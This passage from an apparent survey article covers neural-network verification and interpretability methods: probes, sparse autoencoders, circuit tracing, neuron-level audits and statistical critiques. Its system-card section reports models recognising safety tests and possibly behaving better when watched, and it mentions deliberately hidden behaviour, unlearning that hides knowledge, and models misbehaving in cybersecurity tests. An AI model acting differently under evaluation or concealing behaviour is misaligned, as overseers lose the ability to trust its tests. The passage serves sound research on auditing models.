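Tensor parallelism splits every calculation between two GPUs. It reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose first table of weights alone takes up about 4 gigabytes. But in deeper networks it relied partly on intervals, which made the bounds far too wide.

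With the other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of the weights. The GPUs assemble a layer's full weights just before they need them, then discard the copy. Each GPU still does the whole calculation in the usual order, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Sharding reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, and the verifier completed a proof for one of the classifiers for 100 kinds of object.

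Splitting the weights helps less once branch and bound starts, because most of the memory then goes to the slopes α. A verifier stores separate slopes for each case it handles at once. If 100,000 ReLUs have an uncertain sign and the verifier handles 10,000 cases at once, storing one four-byte slope for each ReLU in each case already takes 4 gigabytes, however the weights are stored. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should split the slopes. Even if that succeeds, the number of cases a verifier can handle will grow only in proportion to the number of GPUs, while each additional uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases it must handle.

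### Controllers in a loop

A network that controls a machine affects its own later inputs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presents the results of a separate competition for such systems, published in July 2026. They have the form

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)),

where x is the state of the machine, u is the network's command, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. To verify such a system over a period of time, a tool can calculate a range for the commands, use f to find a range for the next states, and repeat.

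Errors in the computed ranges can build up quickly. Suppose x is a vehicle's offset from the middle of its lane, between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves the vehicle by u = −0.5x, which halves the offset. A tool that keeps separate ranges for x and u uses only the fact that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its range for x + u is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range reaches almost 58 in each direction, while the true offset is at most 0.001 in either direction. Tools for closed loops therefore have to keep track of how the command u depends on the state x.

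With a Lyapunov function, a verifier doesn't have to follow the system step by step. The function is a quantity V that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the example, V = x² works, because its next value is (0.5x)² = 0.25x². A proof about one step then covers any number of steps. The 275-parameter drone controller is a benchmark of this kind. Each of its 80 properties concerns a ring of states in which V lies between two values, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and refuted the other 12.

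In another benchmark, the verifier must determine whether a controller always keeps a system within a set of safe states if it starts there. The verifier must cover every state within given limits, which is much more than a small region around one example. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions in 2025, with six proofs and six refutations, but the systems had only two to six state variables. In the drone benchmark, a small network trained to imitate the real equations stands in for the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to that network and not to the equations.

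### Language models

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A black-box verifier, which can only submit prompts and read the replies, may have to try every one. Suppose it has tried all but one and every reply was harmless. Another model could give the same replies to all those prompts and a harmful one to the last, and the verifier could not tell the two models apart. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for any verifier that is never wrong, and concludes that such verification is practical only for sets of prompts whose structure the verifier can exploit.

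A verifier that reads the weights can check many prompts at once, but this works less well for text than for images. A pixel's brightness can vary over a range, and a verifier can compute bounds on the network's output for the whole range. Each position in a text holds one of 128,000 separate token embeddings. A range wide enough to include them all would consist almost entirely of points that match no token. The bounds would therefore be very loose, and a counterexample at one of those points would not correspond to any prompt.

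Agarwal and colleagues propose to replace the transformer with a simpler machine that existing methods can analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a number on each transition between them. To find its output for a text, one multiplies the numbers along each possible path through the states and adds up the results. They start from a transformer with one layer and one attention head, whose result for a text of n tokens is a weighted average:

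(v₁e^(q·k₁) + … + vₙe^(q·kₙ)) / (e^(q·k₁) + … + e^(q·kₙ)).

Here k and v are lists of numbers calculated from each token, and q comes from the last token. For a given q, a program can read the text from left to right and keep running totals of the top and bottom of this fraction. This turns attention into a process that updates a memory after each token.

To get from there to an automaton, they build a large table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the beginning and ending joined together. If the network simply counts how often the letter "a" occurs, for instance, the rows for beginnings with zero, one and two "a"s look like this:

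| | Ending with no "a" | One "a" | Two "a"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning with no "a" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One "a" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two "a"s | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is the one above it plus 1 in every column. However large the table grows, two rows are enough to produce all the others, and an automaton with two states can do the counting. In general, the automaton needs as many states as the table has independent rows. If that number is too large, the method keeps only the most important part of the table, and the automaton is then an approximation.

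The size of the table makes the method impractical for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion beginnings of just two tokens and as many endings, so the table has about 3 × 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say its size kept them from trying the method on real transformers. They also leave out the other parts of a transformer layer and all further layers.

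Jiang and colleagues verified programs in the small language C-RASP instead of transformers themselves. For example, a program that recognises balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and rejects the text if the closing ones are ever ahead or if the final counts differ. Jiang and colleagues translated such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and used an existing tool to check properties for inputs of every length.

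They used the tool to search for small programs that behave exactly like a given one. A search algorithm proposes a program, and the tool either proves that the two always agree or returns an input on which they differ, which the search then uses. This succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within 300 seconds each. The balanced-brackets task took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking. In a harder test, where the program had to fit a set of examples and obey a partial specification, it succeeded on 11 of the 18 tasks.

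Existing translations from transformers into C-RASP work only for certain idealised models, so nobody can yet apply the method to a language model's weights. A proof about a program that resembles the model would not cover inputs where the two behave differently.

### Properties without a specification

So far, verifiers have mostly proved local robustness, limits on outputs, and the stability of small controllers. People who rely on a language model want to know that it is honest and will not help anyone do harm. Neither property has an agreed specification, so a verifier has nothing to prove, however fast it is. Jiang and colleagues note that even robustness still lacks a suitable definition for text. They suggest measuring how many characters or words differ, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

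Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to covering honesty and harmlessness. It has two sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. The designers took a sentence, produced variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains these lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier, a small network with 128 hidden units, gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

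α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, with 433 proofs and 647 refutations. A proof shows that the classifier recognises the question in all the variants the designers produced, but another rewording may fall outside the box. A refutation may rest on a point in the box that no sentence produces. The language model that turns sentences into numbers is outside the proof altogether. And even a perfect classifier of questions does not make a chatbot answer them truthfully. It could, however, serve as a filter that passes such questions to a fixed, truthful reply.

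A specification can also use a second network to evaluate the outputs of the first. Each of the competition's image generators draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 9 of 21 cases and refuted it in the other 12. But the second network's estimate could be wrong, so the proofs don't establish that the picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance.

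The same would apply to a network that judged whether a chatbot's replies were honest. "The judge gives every reply a score above 0.9" is an exact property that a verifier could in principle prove, but the proof would hold even if some of those replies were dishonest and the judge scored them wrongly. Honesty is also harder to judge because a false reply can be a lie or a mistake. Telling which requires knowing what information the model had when it replied, and the text of the reply does not contain that.

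## What interpretability can read from a network

A model's activations might show whether a false reply is a lie or a mistake. Anyone with the weights can record the activations, so the hard part is working out what they represent.

The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 458,752 units, which researchers usually call neurons. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the stream starts as the token's embedding, the attention heads and neurons in every layer add to it, and the model calculates the scores for the next token from the final list. Each neuron calculates one activation from the stream, multiplies a fixed list of weights by that activation, and adds the result to the stream.

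### Probes and interventions

A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher collects a few thousand labelled statements, runs the model on each, and records a list of activations h, usually the residual stream at one layer. A standard fitting method then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which

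p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is a detector that gives a probability for any new statement. If h is (2, −1), w is (1, −1) and b is −1, then w·h + b is 2 and p is 0.88.

A probe needs so little arithmetic that an operator can run it on every token. But someone has to label the training data, and the probe may learn to detect the wrong property. If the true statements in the training set were shorter than the false ones, it could detect length instead of truth. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

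Researchers test that with interventions, in which they overwrite one or more activations partway through a run and let the rest of the calculation continue. They may replace an activation with zero, its average over many texts, a negative multiple of itself, or its value on another input. If the output changes, the activation affected it. In Bollig's tidy network, which computes the larger of two numbers, the first activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the inputs 93 and 4, it is 89, and setting it to zero changes the output from 93 to 4. This fits the explanation that the activation carries the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. For the inputs 4 and 93, the same intervention changes nothing because the activation is already zero. A researcher who tried only those inputs might wrongly conclude that the activation has no function.

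### Superposition

Reading a network one neuron at a time, the obvious approach, has often failed. Researchers collect the texts or pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common, but some neurons respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

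The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 then responds to both cats and chairs, so it can't be interpreted by itself. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million such pairs, compared with three in this example.

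This code works only if few concepts occur at once. To read it, one can add up the activations of each concept's two neurons. A cat gives the activations (1, 1, 0), so the total is 2 for "cat" and 1 for each of the others, and a cutoff of 1.5 picks out the right concept. But a cat on a chair gives

(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 1).

The total for "bread" is now also 2, although there is no bread. Researchers call this interference. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network could tolerate some interference in exchange for storing far more concepts. If networks do this, the combinations are the things worth reading, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

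### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for the combinations without any labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on recorded activations of the first. For a list of activations x, it calculates a strength for each of its features,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up fixed directions, one per feature:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

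‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The other term penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each list from only a few of them, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The cat's activations (1, 1, 0) show why this can recover concepts. Two features that each copy one neuron would rebuild the list exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (1, 1, 0) would also rebuild it exactly, but with a penalty of only about 1.4λ, because the length of (1, 1, 0) is √2. Training therefore favours one "cat" feature over two features that each copy a neuron.

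The method produces a long list of unlabeled features. A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found up to 34 million features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model.

The rebuilt activations are not exact, and small errors in them can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

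### Tracing a circuit

Features at one layer show what the network represents there, but not how it gets from the prompt to the reply. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what the neurons add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and to all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model".
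2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where its activations differ from the transcoder's. Add each difference back as an "error node", and keep the attention patterns exactly as they were.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution is the earlier feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. The resulting network of features and contributions is an attribution graph.
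4. Remove the parts that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Then group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Intervene on those groups in the original model to see whether the graph predicts the effects.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas.

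In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model name a capital. This group and the Texas features together activated features that make the token "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with something closer to memory.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by pushing the activations of one group of features at a time below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital and left Texas mostly unchanged. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

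They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the example's strongest evidence for the two-step explanation, because that explanation predicted this specific new answer and a memorised sentence about Dallas would not have produced it.

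Some graphs let a reader predict words the model has not written yet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and changing them changed the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

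Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model did.

The replacement model is also a rough copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement and the original ranked the same next token as most likely in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher if the easiest cases were included. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

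The error nodes make the graph's output match the original's exactly, but they fill the gaps with numbers nobody can interpret. They affect later features, and the graph does not show what caused them. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones a safety team most wants to understand, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

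Because the method keeps attention fixed, a graph also cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. It omits the interesting step, in which attention locates the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

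The explanations predict the effects of some interventions better than others. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding two numbers that end in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have changed the answer to 92. The last digit did change, but the answer was 91.

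According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended circuit tracing on other models.

### The return to neurons

Error nodes exist only because the transcoder copies the neurons imperfectly. In 2026 several groups went back to studying the neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) examines how many neurons it takes to account for one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The examples include harder sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb.

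They used 300 pairs of sentences of each of four types to rank the neurons by their effect, kept the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured m, the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong verb. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none)),

where "none" means that all neurons are at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone prefers the right verb as strongly as the whole model does.

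About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. When the researchers averaged out only those 200, almost all of the preference disappeared. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders because those comparisons measured a layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. The researchers also repeated the Dallas study with neurons and found small sets that map a city to its state. They could use these sets to change the answer.

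A circuit can be small without its neurons being readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable too. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

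The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each neuron can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata judges these two poles separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on other subjects, including other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns that the overall score is only a rough guide.

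Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which the set of things a neuron detects grows by small, sensible steps. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find the combination arbitrary.

The essay also revisits InceptionV1, where in 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. This became a standard example of superposition, but Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses the combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were in a version of the same size, trained on the same pictures, with newer design improvements. On this view, the neurons were uninterpretable because of a training problem that engineers have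 since fixed.

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on every pass, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A judge model given only a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

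The test behind that 95% was easy, because the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text, which is easy to tell from a passage about the *Titanic*. A harder test was to predict a neuron's activation token by token and put the predictions into the network in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. So the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active.

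*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John".

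Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to put such contributions into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this technique in July to identify concepts that a model is ready to express at a given point in its processing. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled the fact. However, the J-lens may miss contributions that match no word.

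Superposition could still occur in the residual stream. The small Llama model's 458,752 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so the pressure to compress information is far greater there than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would explain why neurons can be fairly readable even if researchers need trained tools to read the stream.

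The most concrete objection to Goodfire's optimism is that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The group inneratom-ai reports this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), after measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. It has not yet checked for this in the model Goodfire used, and it is still preparing a test of the 90% estimate.

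The two counts differ because the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found settle one grammatical choice, while the 286,000 support everything the model does to predict an ordinary token. Describing the neurons for a single token would take about 7,000 pages, at one line per neuron and 40 lines per page. People can therefore hope to read the part of a network behind one behaviour they have already identified, but they would need programs to analyse the rest.

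Neurons are already useful for some safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which an auditor could have missed by only asking the models questions.

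All of these methods can mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. What researchers learn about a neuron also depends on the prompts they study, but they originally hoped to anticipate behaviour nobody had seen, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

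### Internal readings in system cards

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic now reads models' internal activity during the safety tests for these reports, mainly to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If it does, and behaves better as a result, the test is a poor predictor of its behaviour in ordinary use.

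One tool is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation closely. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the team checked these cases with other methods.

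The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reports how often interpretability readings connect a model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the transcript of each automated test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings show such a connection. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

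Transcripts in which the model recognised the test but did nothing differently score below 6, so the total share with some awareness could be higher than 43%. The more serious gap, as cheema argues, is that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers could measure this effect by suppressing the activations that represent the test and running the same scenarios again.

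The J-lens may help with such audits too. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, describes it as limited but useful for tasks such as suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that auditors can then check.

Anthropic still relies heavily on observed behaviour in its overall judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

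## Why an explanation can fail to predict behaviour

When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", as their explanation had predicted. Many explanations have never passed such a direct test. Some rest on evidence that would also fit a wrong explanation, and others hold only for the inputs that the researchers studied.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

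In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found points in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures activity at thousands of points, and about one in 20 of the points unrelated to the pictures will pass the usual statistical test by chance. Researchers have to correct for the number of tests to avoid such false results.

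Méloux and colleagues describe similar results in AI, where the equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly decided a network's answer, can still look sensible after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

Researchers trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They averaged the activations for each of 1,000 sentences and tested the probes on sentences left out of training. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which many researchers would take as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The team then gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. They could not statistically distinguish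 the real BERT from the random versions at any layer.

A probe can classify reviews well from the activations of a random network because those activations still carry information about the words. "Wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations, and the probe can learn which ones go with good reviews.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose to compare every finding with the same analysis of random networks. The test uses the formula

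p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If 7 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. If none match, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks can be enough, because if none of them match, p is 1/21, just under 0.05. Other versions of the test, such as shuffling the labels, take even less computation.

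Some findings hold up when trained networks are compared with random ones. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers beat the random versions, but its other layers did not. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after the last random layer for about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The trained layers had therefore learned some geography, but comparing the probes only with guessing would also have credited those layers with information already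 in the embeddings.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, were themselves statistical corrections. This is their answer to the objection that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. Their own test can show that training put some information into a layer, but not that the network uses it.

### Several explanations for one network

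Researchers intervene on a network to find out what it uses, but redundancy can mislead them. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, that each copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit by setting units to zero and checking whether the output stays correct. It stays correct without B, so A alone seems to be the circuit. But it also stays correct without A, so B alone passes too. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because both consist of one unit.

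If two parts of a network, A and B, can each do the same job, someone who believes that A is the whole circuit will wrongly predict that removing A breaks the network. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported this kind of redundancy in language models in 2023. When they removed a part that seemed important, other parts compensated, which they called the hydra effect.

In the small example, a different experiment distinguishes between the explanations. With X at 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1. Only an explanation that includes both units predicts both results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

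In an earlier paper from 2025, Méloux and three co-authors counted the explanations of a very small network they had trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit inside the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to read each circuit's units as logical operations such as "and" and "or". That makes roughly 45,500 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. They also started with candidate algorithms and searched the network for activations that might carry them out. They found that several algorithms fitted the network and that the same algorithm could fit in several places.

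The choice among the 85 circuits doesn't affect predictions for the four inputs, because every circuit gives the right output for all of them. The circuits' predictions can differ only if someone interferes with the network or gives it an input other than 0 or 1. With a language model, however, researchers can test a circuit on only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so circuits with identical results in those tests may still differ on other prompts.

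In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe two explanations that did not carry over to new inputs. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT and saw a clear pattern. In another dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to sentences that did not fit the pattern. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance.

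Researchers disagree about whether a network has one true explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract, and that the fit between an explanation and a network is well defined. Méloux and colleagues respond to such views by arguing that even if a true explanation exists, researchers still need evidence that singles it out. They prefer to judge an explanation by how well it helps predict and control the network, and they advise reporting all the explanations when several are equally good.

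### The cost of finding a small circuit

Even if researchers agree on what counts as a good circuit, they may not be able to find one. A simple layered network of 100 neurons contains about 5 × 10²⁰ different sets of 20 neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out which kinds of circuit a computer can find without searching through so many sets. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are set to zero. Depending on the definition, it must do so for one known input or for every possible input.

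| What the researcher asks for | For one known input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | In a class thought to be harder still |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast | Unknown |
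| Neurons that are active on one set of examples and inactive on another | Fast | Unknown |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, such as verifying ReLU networks, so no method can solve every instance of one quickly unless P equals NP. The problems in the column for every input are harder still, because even checking an answer is difficult. Checking a circuit on one input only requires running the circuit and the network once each, but checking it on all inputs requires proving that the two never differ, which is itself a verification problem.

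Finding the smallest circuit is no easier in shallow networks in general. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either, because Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of fast approximation.

The fourth row of the table describes a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. Suppose the output is right with all the neurons in place and wrong with none. If the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, the output must change from right to wrong at some point. The circuit just before that change is quasi-minimal, and the next neuron removed is an essential one. A computer can find such a change without trying every step, by checking the halfway point and then halving the remaining stretch each time. With 500,000 neurons, this takes at most 19 runs. But the circuit may contain one essential neuron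 and thousands of useless ones.

Popular programs for finding circuits work in a similar way. One, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Because the program is fast, Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why such programs often find something real, yet return circuits that have unnecessary parts, vary with the settings and fail on inputs outside the test set.

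These are worst-case results, and verifiers have solved thousands of instances of an NP-complete problem. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete circuit problems into logic puzzles for existing solvers. They say trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they think the evidence so far points the other way. A circuit also doesn't have to be the smallest one to be useful. For example, nobody has shown that the 200 neurons that choose between "is" and "are" in Llama are the fewest possible. For predicting behaviour, a few unnecessary neurons matter less than the gap between the tested inputs and all inputs.

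### The part nobody has explained

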